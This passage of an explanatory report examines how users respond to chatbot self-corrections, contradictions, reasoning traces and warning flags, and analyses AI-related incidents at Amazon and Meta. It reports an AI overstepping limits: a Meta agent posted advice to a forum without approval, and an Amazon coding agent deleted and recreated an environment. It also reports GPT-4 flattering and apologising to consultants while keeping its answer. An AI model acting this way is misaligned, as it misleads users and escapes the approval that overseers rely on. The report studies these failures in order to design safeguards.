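Sen and Lee explain the benefit of self-correction in three steps. The user takes the correction as a sign of honesty, blames the error on incomplete information rather than incompetence, and then expects the chatbot to be more reliable in future. The second step comes from attribution theory, a branch of psychology about how people explain behaviour. Sen and Lee also draw on research into trust between people, which distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. After a failure of competence, the most effective way to repair trust is to show that one can find and fix the problem.

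Participants' comments fit all three steps. One wrote that Drew's willingness to check its statements "makes him appear more honest", and another that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". The second participant was mistaken, because Drew followed a fixed script and kept making the same false claims to other participants. Correcting an answer does not by itself change a commercial chatbot's model either, so the next customer may get the same wrong answer. The comments can't show that these thoughts caused the higher ratings, because Sen and Lee did not measure the three steps separately.

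*Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) reports earlier experiments that had the comparison groups the Drew experiment lacks, though they used typing errors. It analyses the ratings of 518 people who had chatted with an automated agent. For some of them, the agent typed "helo" for "help" and "talking" for "taking" and then corrected both. For others it left the errors uncorrected, and for the rest it made none. On a seven-point scale of how human the agent seemed, it averaged 4.07 with corrected errors, 3.50 with uncorrected errors and 3.45 with no errors, so correction raised the rating but the errors alone made almost no difference. Afterwards, 66 of the 173 people who saw uncorrected errors failed to identify them, compared with 23 of the 156 who saw corrected ones.

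The effect also appears when people know the agent is a chatbot. In another experiment, Bluvstein and colleagues showed 386 people a chat in which the agent either typed "esle" and corrected it to "else" or made no mistake. Among those who knew it was a chatbot, the correction raised its humanness score from 2.53 to 3.25. Across all participants, helpfulness ratings also rose, from 4.10 to 4.59. But in a live chat with 385 people, the gain in helpfulness was only 0.2 points and not statistically significant.

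These results partly support Sen and Lee's explanation. Bluvstein and colleagues argue that a correction shows an attentive mind that cares how it comes across, which is close to the idea of honesty. The results offer little support for the idea of competence, because people did not treat a typing error as a sign of the agent's general ability. Unlike a typing error, a false statement about deleting snapshots is a good reason to doubt the agent's next statement about storage. Bluvstein and colleagues say it is unclear whether incorrect information would have the same effect as a typing error.

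People's preferences among apologies also suggest that the kind of error matters. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) had 162 people read three stories in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot gets a reservation time wrong, invents a citation, or suggests she go into nursing or teaching because she is a woman. Participants then chose between two apologies at a time, each followed by the same successful fix. The rote apology was only "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, such as a missed time-zone difference, and the empathic one acknowledged the trouble the mistake might have caused.

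Participants preferred the explanatory apology for the reservation and the empathic one for the career advice. For the invented citation, no preference was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The content of the explanations may be the reason. The reservation error had a single cause, a missed time zone, and the correction removed it. For the citation, the chatbot explained that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. This is true, but it applies equally to the replacement citation in the same message.

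The reasons people gave also suggest that they can like an explanation without trusting the chatbot more. About half of those who chose the explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, but only 4.5% said it made the chatbot seem more trustworthy. As reasons for rejecting it, 12.4% of participants mentioned excuses or shifting the blame, and 6.8% said the explanation reduced the chatbot's credibility. Ashktorab and colleagues did not measure trust after each apology. And because Alice found every mistake herself, the chatbot could not show that it can find its own errors, which Sen and Lee consider an important part of the repair.

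An apology alone may do more for a chatbot's likeability than for its perceived competence. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by machines, cites an earlier experiment in which an apology restored an agent's likeability but only partly restored its perceived intelligence. Drew scored higher on trustworthiness and expertise by about the same amount, perhaps because its correction included evidence as well as an admission. The review lists twelve components of an apology, including a promise to reform and a demonstration that the offender has kept it. A chatbot can easily write the promise, but keeping it would usually require its developer to change something.

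### Should the correction be obvious?

Designers also have to decide how openly a chatbot should announce a correction. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, faced this question while designing an assistant for watches and smart glasses. A tiny model on the device immediately writes the first four to eight words of an answer, and a much larger model on a remote server continues it. The user has already seen the opening, so the larger model can't delete it if it is wrong. The larger model had to correct 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of eight-word openings and 16.4% of 16-word openings.

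Cheng and colleagues tried three ways for the larger model to correct a bad opening. In the explicit mode, it writes "Correction:" and a direct sentence about the error before giving the full answer. In the natural mode, it moves towards the right answer with a bridging sentence of at most twelve words, as a fluent speaker might. In the humorous mode, it treats the bad opening as deliberate and uses a joke to return to the right answer. Fifteen people each ranked the three versions for ten questions. They liked the natural mode best and the explicit mode least.

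This result is a poor guide for advice that people act on. The participants ranked the responses by preference, and the experiment did not test whether they noticed the error or remembered the right answer. The wrong opening was also only eight words long and the correction came directly after it, so they had little time to believe the error. In the Drew experiment, participants had several minutes of conversation between the error and the correction.

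Cheng and colleagues also describe the natural mode inconsistently. In one place they say that it moves away from the error without flagging it, and in another that it acknowledges the error naturally. If the chatbot tells the administrator "You can safely switch retention off" and then moves on to exporting snapshots without flagging the error, she may think the export is optional. Cheng and colleagues recommend the explicit mode when the stakes are high. They don't report testing that advice, but a clearly marked correction is harder to overlook, and the Drew experiment gives some reason to think that it need not ruin the chatbot's reputation.

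### When the model argues back

Some models defend an answer when a user challenges it. The best-known example comes from *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of Boston Consulting Group staff who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate the model's output, so the larger figure may cover everyone who took part, but neither account explains the difference.

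The replies escalated in three stages. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and analysis to support it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes much of this material as unrequested and warns that the volume could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement. If the consultant pushed further, the model apologised, flattered her and assured her that it was making an effort, but kept its conclusion. If she still objected, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship.

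The second stage is the most relevant to self-correction, because the model apologised without changing its answer. Sometimes it admitted errors but described them as minor, or blamed the user for not supplying data. To a user, these replies could look much like Drew's correction. If people read an apology as a sign of honesty and competence, it can lead them to trust the chatbot even though the error remains. The administrator would do better to ignore the tone and check whether the instruction has changed, and why.

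It is less clear how often the model was defending a real mistake. The education researcher Stephen Downes doubts that the business task had a correct answer, and points out that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4. If several brands were reasonable investments, a model that defended one of them at length was not necessarily refusing to admit an error. Many of the consultants' prompts also asked for clarification or justification, and justifying a recommendation generally requires arguing for it. The study therefore shows how an older model responded to challenges, but it is weak evidence about how often current models refuse to correct their errors.

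Walsh reports two recommendations that apply whatever the frequency: checking facts outside the chat, where the model can't influence the person doing the checking, and having a separate "judge" model criticise the output. Both resemble the web page and Dr. Kerry in the Drew experiment, where outside sources corrected the false belief about as well as Drew did but left Drew with lower ratings. A company that cares most about accuracy can accept the lower ratings, and in some cases it should want less trust in a chatbot that makes errors.

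### Repeated corrections and wrong ones

Drew made one error and corrected it once. Sen and Lee note that self-correction might stop working after repeated mistakes, but they did not test for such a threshold. They cite a 2023 experiment with robots by Esterwood and Robert, in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trustworthiness after repeated failures. They also cite a 2024 study in which users' trust rose above its starting level after they saw that a system had improved. Both findings suggest that users eventually judge a system by its record. If so, a support chatbot that retracted an instruction every day would get less credit each time, even if every retraction was right.

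Outside the laboratory, the replacement answer can also be wrong. Axios remarks, without giving data, that chatbots often make another error after admitting a mistake. Lee's experiment with small open models gives a rough idea of how often this happens. At the rates he found for Qwen3-4B with longer replies, 100 challenges produce about 15 corrections and 9 cases where the model abandons a right answer. Nearly four in ten of these changes are for the worse, not counting any switches from one wrong answer to another.

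At the same rates, a support chatbot that was right 95% of the time would correct about 2 wrong answers and abandon about 13 right ones per 100 challenges. A user who took each change as a sign of honesty and competence would replace good advice with bad about six times out of seven.

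## How readers treat answers that contradict themselves

When a chatbot contradicts itself without correcting the error, as in the second version of the storage chatbot's answer, readers have to notice the problem themselves. Experiments suggest that a contradiction deters some readers from accepting a wrong answer, though many still accept it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Each person had three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases. In nine of those, the participant gave the same wrong answer, with an average confidence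 of 6.15 out of 7.

Participants who noticed a contradiction often questioned ChatGPT further. In one case, ChatGPT's output included both the claim that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo and the claim that each city had hosted them twice. Another participant had to find out whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first gave the car's date as 2008, then changed it to 2006. The participant checked the details over three more rounds and reached the right answer.

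The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 308 American adults, publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data. Participants answered factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant's final answer matched Theta's.

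| Theta's answer | No explanation or sources | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When answers came with no explanation or sources, people followed the wrong ones more often than the right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. The useful comparisons are therefore within each row. An explanation alone raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.

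Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When participants opened a source for a wrong answer, they got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they did not. They were still wrong nearly two thirds of the time after opening a source, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta agreed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. In another, it answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Participants adopted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent (*p* = .002).

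The comparison between contradictory and consistent explanations is the weakest part of the experiment. Kim and colleagues planned it in advance, but they did not assign the contradictions, which occurred by chance in the text ChatGPT wrote. As a result, the contradictory explanations belong to three questions and the consistent ones to nine others. People may find some answers easier to doubt than others, such as the claim that two thirds of a continent's people live in one country. A better test would use both a consistent and a contradictory explanation for every question and assign them at random.

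No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer. It also leaves unclear whether a contradictory explanation is better than none. Participants adopted about 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, which is too close to the 69.7% for those with contradictory explanations to establish a difference. The contradictions may only have cancelled an explanation's persuasive effect.

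The contradictions were also easy to find, since each was within a single paragraph of fewer than 180 words and took no special knowledge to notice. About seven in ten participants still adopted the answer. The administrator knows more about storage than these participants knew about echidnas, but a contradiction in the answer she reads may be harder to find if it is spread across two pages of menu paths.

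### Contradictions and omissions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a model explain step by step whether the behaviour described in each of 400 scenarios was morally acceptable. Each scenario paired an image with a short text. The researchers left some explanations intact and edited others to omit a step, contradict an earlier statement or include an invented detail. Each of 800 people saw one explanation and its verdict, said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

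| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

These results support the idea that contradictions warn readers, and they don't depend on three questions. But 31% of people missed the contradiction even though the researchers asked them directly whether there was an error. Nobody asks the administrator that question, so she may be more likely to miss a contradiction.

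People who missed an error in a flawed explanation rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, almost the same as people who saw an intact explanation. Those who reported an error rated them at 3.30 and 1.99. Noticing the error may not be the whole cause of the difference, because the researchers could not assign people to notice it. People who already agreed with the verdict may have read the reasoning less critically. The experiment also asked only for opinions, so it did not test how people would use the answer.

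Confident wording made errors harder to see. People reported an error in 40.5% of explanations with phrases such as "without doubt", 47.0% of those in a neutral tone, and 50.4% of those with words such as "might", but their trust barely changed across the three.

Omissions are a problem for automatic checkers too. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, which caught 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions. A prompt aimed at omissions raised their detection to 90% but also produced false alarms on half of the intact explanations. Omissions are also common in unedited explanations. In a separate sample from the same six models, an automatic judge found them in roughly 56–68% of explanations.

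### Stated corrections and silent rewrites

The difference between contradictions and omissions matters when software edits an answer. Suppose the storage chatbot writes both "You can safely switch retention off" and "Switching it off deletes every existing snapshot." A second program that detects the conflict could change the text in at least three ways.

| Change | New text |
|---|---|
| Stated correction | "I wrote above that you can safely switch retention off. That was wrong, because it deletes every existing snapshot. Export them first." |
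| Silent rewrite that fixes the error | "Export your snapshots, then switch retention off. This deletes the copies on the server." |
| Silent rewrite that keeps the error | "You can safely switch retention off." |

The second version is best if the administrator has not seen the first draft, because it is short and she never reads the false statement. If she has seen the draft, she may already have passed the instruction on to a colleague, and she would not learn from the second version that she should retract it. The stated correction shows her which sentence to discard. It may also harm the chatbot's credibility less than a correction from another source would, as the Drew experiment found.

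The third version is the most dangerous because it removes the warning and leaves the error. This turns the contradiction into an omission. In Park and colleagues' study, 69.0% of participants reported contradictions, while 39.4% reported omissions. If the contradictions caused the whole gap in the Theta experiment, smoothing them over would lead about 14 more readers in every 100 to adopt a wrong answer. Both results are rough guides to how readers would treat storage advice, but both suggest that more readers would accept the error in the consistent version.

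A program that only compares sentences can't distinguish the second version from the third, because a contradiction doesn't show which statement is false, or whether both are. The program needs something to check against, such as the manual for the right software version. Without that, it is safer to leave both sentences and point out the conflict. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest detecting inconsistencies automatically and highlighting them, although they did not test this.

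Developers could also mislead themselves if they judge a chatbot by how often it contradicts itself. By that measure, all three versions may count as improvements, including the one that causes the administrator to lose her snapshots.

### Does showing the reasoning help?

Another way to warn readers might be to show them how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with 125 high-school graduates. Each saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, with answers from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had enough schooling to follow the arguments but usually could not solve the problems. They earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

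The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each other group also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
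| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than 4 points. The group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that both traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, but their figures don't support this for traces.

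The arguments for and against gave the best results on wrong answers, and asking a model for the case against its answer takes little compute. But each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, and the researchers report no significance tests. By a simple calculation, two groups would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and the largest difference on wrong answers is 11 points.

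After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model got there. When they found a full trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers with traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so seeing bad reasoning may warn people of an error, much as a contradiction does. But because participants judged the answer first, rejecting it may instead have made them less inclined to call its reasoning helpful.

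People were poor judges of which explanation reflected the model's actual work. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation, although a different model had written them afterwards with instructions to defend the answer. They rated the full traces, which R1 had produced while working out its answer, helpful 56.5% of the time.

People who saw summaries accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw full traces, so there is no sign here that summaries mislead readers by hiding the false starts and doubts that might put them on guard. Length may explain why the full traces had no advantage. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that its 18 participants understood traces more accurately, and with less effort, from interactive diagrams than from the raw text.

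### Who checks an answer elsewhere?

Participants in these experiments could use only the sources they were given. The administrator can open the manual, so an unflagged error need not harm her if she habitually checks answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied that habit in 199 people. Each answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot whose suggested answer was already on the screen. The suggestion was right for three questions and wrong for three. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

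Most participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Of the participants, 82 visited at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, while 63 visited none during the whole experiment. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked (*p* = .92), as one would expect when errors are not flagged.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult websites or other AI tools, and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the six questions, so people who had checked and found the chatbot wrong may have lowered their ratings, though the researchers treat trust as an attitude that people brought with them. Participants were also more likely to visit websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but these judgements were unreliable, as they led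 people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

Checking helped less than one might hope, as the number of ordinary websites people visited did not predict whether they got the answer right. This is probably largely because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict or a detail is easy to miss. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer is a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot answered the mosquito, which many web pages about deadly animals would seem to support. Checking a manual that states plainly what a storage setting does should be more useful.

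People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more tools than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who consults several tools, not from consulting them.

The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner. Half of the participants used a neutral version, and the others used a warm one that gave the same information with emojis and began with "Amazing question!" Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (*p* = .030). This result needs repeating because the effect was not significant across all answers (*p* = .077), and people with the warm chatbot did not get significantly more questions wrong. If it holds up, a friendly tone makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot after they have checked other sources,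 which would be hard for them to notice. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when the researchers asked how they had decided what to trust.

These participants probably checked more than most people do. They had a search button beside the chatbot and knew that an extension was recording the pages they opened. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. In the Theta experiment, where checking meant clicking a link under the answer, 61% of participants never did.

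### Do warnings make unflagged answers more believable?

If readers can't be relied on to notice errors or check for them, a monitor could flag doubtful answers. But this might make readers trust the unflagged answers more, even when those are wrong. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported a similar effect in experiments with news headlines and named it the implied truth effect. When some false headlines carried warnings, people believed those headlines less, but they found the false headlines without warnings slightly more believable than did people who saw no warnings.

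A missing warning can mean that nobody has checked a headline, or that somebody has checked it and found nothing wrong. A reader who assumes the second will believe the headline more. Pennycook and colleagues found that marking some true headlines as verified removed this effect, since a headline with no mark then looked unchecked.

The same could happen with a chatbot that flags some of its answers, because readers who are used to seeing flags might treat a missing one as reassurance. None of the experiments described here tests this. A test would need two groups who read the same unflagged answers, with only one group also seeing flags on other answers. The Theta experiment does suggest that people read meaning into what is missing. Every participant saw some answers with sources and some without, and 29 of them said they had gone against Theta because an answer had no sources. One called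 the lack of links "a red flag".

Some reassurance would be justified, because a monitor that works at all leaves fewer errors among the unflagged answers. The danger is that people stop checking those answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the monitor flags 30, which include 20 of the 50 errors. If checking an answer always reveals any error in it, a careful user who checks half of all answers at random will catch about 25 errors. If she then switches to checking only the flagged answers, she will make 30 checks instead of 500 but catch only 20 errors.

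The same flags can only help someone who never checked anything, provided she acts on them. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the 63 people who never looked elsewhere would have the most to gain from flags, and the 82 who looked elsewhere for every question would have the most to lose. An operator who wants to know whether flags help should therefore measure how often people check the unflagged answers before and after the flags appear.

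Marking answers as verified might prevent the problem, as it did with headlines, but only if the mark means someone has compared the answer with a reliable source. If the chatbot marked every answer that its monitor did not flag, it would mark 30 wrong answers as verified.

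## Wrong operational advice at Amazon and Meta in March 2026

People in the experiments above had little to lose by believing a wrong answer. In March 2026, engineers at Amazon and Meta applied inaccurate advice from AI tools to live systems. At Amazon this caused an outage in the online shop, and at Meta it let employees open data they weren't authorised to see.

### Amazon's outdated wiki

On 5 March, Amazon's website failed for about six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The Financial Times counted four serious incidents on the site within a week.

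The following Tuesday, Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly meeting. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each fault affected many systems or customers. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the newspaper traced the pattern back to the third quarter of 2025 and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

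Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon accused the Financial Times of inaccuracies and said the newspaper had already corrected some of its claims.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who asks an AI tool what to do and then makes the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. Amazon was also describing one week, while the Financial Times was describing several months, so Amazon's count of one doesn't refute a longer trend, and the briefing note doesn't show that AI caused that week's outages. The deleted line is weak evidence for either side, because someone could have removed it for being wrong or for being embarrassing.

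According to the Financial Times, Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. CNBC reported that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, which could mean extra checks short of a sign-off.

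Amazon has not said which outage followed the wiki advice. Fortune's headline for Roytburg's article linked the website's crashes to the advice, but Amazon attributed the six-hour outage only to "a software code deployment". That explanation does not settle whether the advice played a part, because an engineer can follow bad advice while deploying code that people wrote.

Amazon calls the cause of the AI-related incident "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting an engineer's error spread further than it should have. Better containment would have limited the harm, but with accurate advice the engineer might not have made the error. Amazon had responded similarly to a December 2025 outage, described in Landymore's *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. Engineers at its cloud division had let a coding agent called Kiro make changes, and its decision to "delete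 and recreate the environment" led to a 13-hour disruption. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". A company that attributes each incident only to the last human mistake will record few AI errors.

### Meta's unapproved forum post

The Meta incident began on an internal forum where employees ask each other technical questions. The Information, which saw an incident report and internal messages, reported that an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. This one posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

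The agent should have shown the reply only to the engineer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. Relying on other outlets, Techzine's *AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta* identifies the employee as the person who had asked the original question.

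Meta said nobody mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Meta has not disclosed what the agent advised, which setting the employee changed or how anyone noticed the exposure.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the employee interacting with the agent knew it was a bot, because the post's footer carried a disclaimer. If the disclaimer counts as a flag, it has a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 100%, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. Readers can take it as a general warning about the agent, but they can't use it to decide which answer to check first.

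Clayton also said the agent only gave bad advice, which a human could have done too. That is true, and any check that stops a colleague's bad advice from causing damage should also stop an agent's. But The Verge points out that a human might have tested the answer or thought harder before sharing it. Colleagues who don't know an answer can also choose not to reply, whereas an agent usually answers when asked. Whether the agent made the forum more dangerous depends on whether its answers are wrong more often than employees' answers, and Meta has published neither error rate.

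According to Clayton, the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". People ask for advice because they don't know better, so checks are the only realistic safeguard. Clayton did not say which checks would have worked.

### Where a warning could have come

In both incidents, the same sequence of steps led from a question to a change on a working system. The last column of the table lists warnings that could have interrupted that sequence. Neither company has said whether it had any of these warnings in place.

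| Step | Amazon | Meta | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | An engineer consulted an AI tool | An engineer gave a colleague's question to an agent | "This concerns a critical system" |
| Source | An outdated internal wiki | Not disclosed | The page is old or has no owner |
| Advice | Inaccurate | Inaccurate, and posted without approval | The advice conflicts with the live settings, or the post is awaiting approval |
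| Human action | The engineer followed it | An employee followed it | A preview shows the effect, or a second person objects |
| Effect | An outage that spread further than it should have | Staff could see restricted data for about two hours | An alarm sounds after the change reaches a small group |
| Discovery | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The wiki page or forum post is marked as wrong |

The warning at the discovery step protects the next person. Even after the system is restored, a tool can again draw wrong advice from an outdated wiki page, and anyone who searches for the same problem can still find a forum post.

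If the agent at Meta had shown its reply only to the engineer who used it, the engineer could have checked the reply before it reached the forum. The engineer might still have passed it on unchanged.

### Why checking the text would probably have failed

A check on the text can miss an error that comes from an outdated page. Suppose the company's wiki describes version 8 of the storage software, in which switching off snapshot retention keeps existing snapshots, but the server now runs version 9, which deletes them. The storage chatbot finds the page and answers, "You can safely switch retention off. Existing snapshots will stay."

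The answer is fluent and contains no contradiction. A faithfulness check, which tests whether a source supports an answer, would pass it because the wiki supports it. Asking the chatbot again would probably produce the same advice, since it would read the same page. A second model that reviewed the answer against that page would also miss the error.

Such a monitor checks whether the answer matches the wiki page, but the administrator needs to know whether the answer is true of her server. Once the software changed, an answer could match the page and still be wrong. If the chatbot ignored the wiki and correctly warned that the snapshots would disappear, a strict faithfulness check would flag that correct answer.

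Amazon's advice may have been of this kind, but Amazon's word "inferred" is ambiguous. The tool may have repeated an instruction that was once right, or drawn a conclusion that the page never supported. In the second case, a faithfulness check could have caught the error. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes the advice as confident and attributes it to a misinterpretation of the page, but Amazon said neither.

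The chatbot might follow the outdated page even if it could answer correctly without it, as GPT-5.5 usually did with outdated medical guidance in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments. Giving the guidance an explicit end date helped in those experiments, so the wiki's editors could write "This applies only up to version 8" at the top of the page. But someone would have to remember to add that note when version 9 arrives, and the page is out of date because nobody remembered to update it.

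### Checks before the change

The easiest check is on the source's age and owner. Wharton recommends forcing agents to cite up-to-date sources, which requires a way to identify them. A tool can easily read the date of a page's last edit, but fixing a typo changes that date even if the instructions are old. Periodic confirmation by a named owner is better evidence that the content is current, but it takes regular work that people tend to postpone.

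A fixed age limit is also crude. Suppose a page gives five facts about a system, and each has a 2% chance of becoming false in any month. The chance that all five still hold after *t* months is

0.98^(5*t*),

which is 90% after one month, 55% after six and 30% after a year. A six-month limit would pass many pages that are already wrong, and it would flag pages about settings that never change. Comparing the last review with the last change to the system itself would be more useful. In the storage example, the tool would warn the administrator that nobody had reviewed the page since the upgrade to version 9. None of this helps with advice that has no source at all, such as a repair instruction that one personal-agent system invented.

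The chatbot can also check its advice against the live configuration. If it looked up the server's software version before answering, it would find that the wiki described a different one. This check catches renamed settings, retired servers and other differences between the page and the system. But the configuration records the current state and may not show what a change would do. The chatbot could see that retention is on and that the server holds 212 snapshots without learning that turning retention off deletes them.

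The main drawback is that the tool needs permission to read live settings, and it may see things that the person asking should not. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) quotes a vice president at the security company Delinea who recommends giving agents the least access they need. Read-only access to a few settings would be a reasonable compromise.

A dry run goes further by working out the effect of a change without making it. Before an engineer confirms a change, Terraform, a widely used program for managing cloud systems, lists what it would create, alter or destroy. The administrator would stop if she saw a preview with the line "This will delete 212 snapshots", even if she and the chatbot both trusted the old wiki. At Meta, a preview might have listed the employees about to gain access to the data. The engineer could then have seen that the list was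 far too long without knowing why the advice was wrong.

Dry runs differ in how much they show. The dry-run option for Amazon's EC2 virtual servers only checks whether the user has permission to make the request, so a harmful command can pass. Even a good preview shows only the effects its designers included, and may miss effects on other programs that depend on the altered setting. Engineers also stop reading long previews carefully if the changes shown are nearly always harmless. Using an existing preview takes about a minute, but building one for an in-house system can be a large project.

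Knowles also quotes Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the security company Bonfy.AI, who recommends a tool his company sells that an agent can call to check whether data is safe to use or send. He says such controls would have prevented the exposure at Meta or at least reduced it. He describes a case in which an engineer asked the agent for help directly, but by Meta's account the agent only wrote a post and a person made the change. A check on the data the agent handled would not have caught that change, though one that also inspected the agent's posts might have flagged the advice as dangerous. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, describes the problem more accurately. He says the agent didn't need privileged access because it "just needed a human to trust its output".

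### A second approver

Asking another person to approve a change can catch errors that no program checks for. For example, a storage specialist may remember that version 9 changed how retention works. According to Landymore, employees told the Financial Times that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person in two AI-related outages at Amazon's cloud division.

How much an approver helps depends on what he consults. Suppose the engineer catches 60% of wrong instructions and an approver working independently catches 60% of the rest. Then 16% get through. If the approver only looks up the same wiki page and so misses everything the engineer missed, 40% get through, the same as with no approver. The approver should therefore see the preview or the current manual as well as the advice. Approval can even do harm if each person checks less carefully because the other is also checking.

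It also takes the most staff time of these checks. If a department makes 1,000 changes a week and each approval takes 15 minutes, approvals take 250 hours, or the full working week of about six engineers. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that a sign-off rule would add to the workload of a company that had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. Limiting approvals to the 50 riskiest changes would reduce the time to 12.5 hours, and the "controlled friction" that CNBC reported sounds similar. An approver is most useful for changes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

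### Checks after the change

In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to a small share of servers or customers and watch the results before extending it. Software can reverse the change automatically if errors rise. Staged rollouts address the fault Amazon identified, which was that an error's effects spread too far, and they work whether the error came from a wiki, a chatbot or an engineer.

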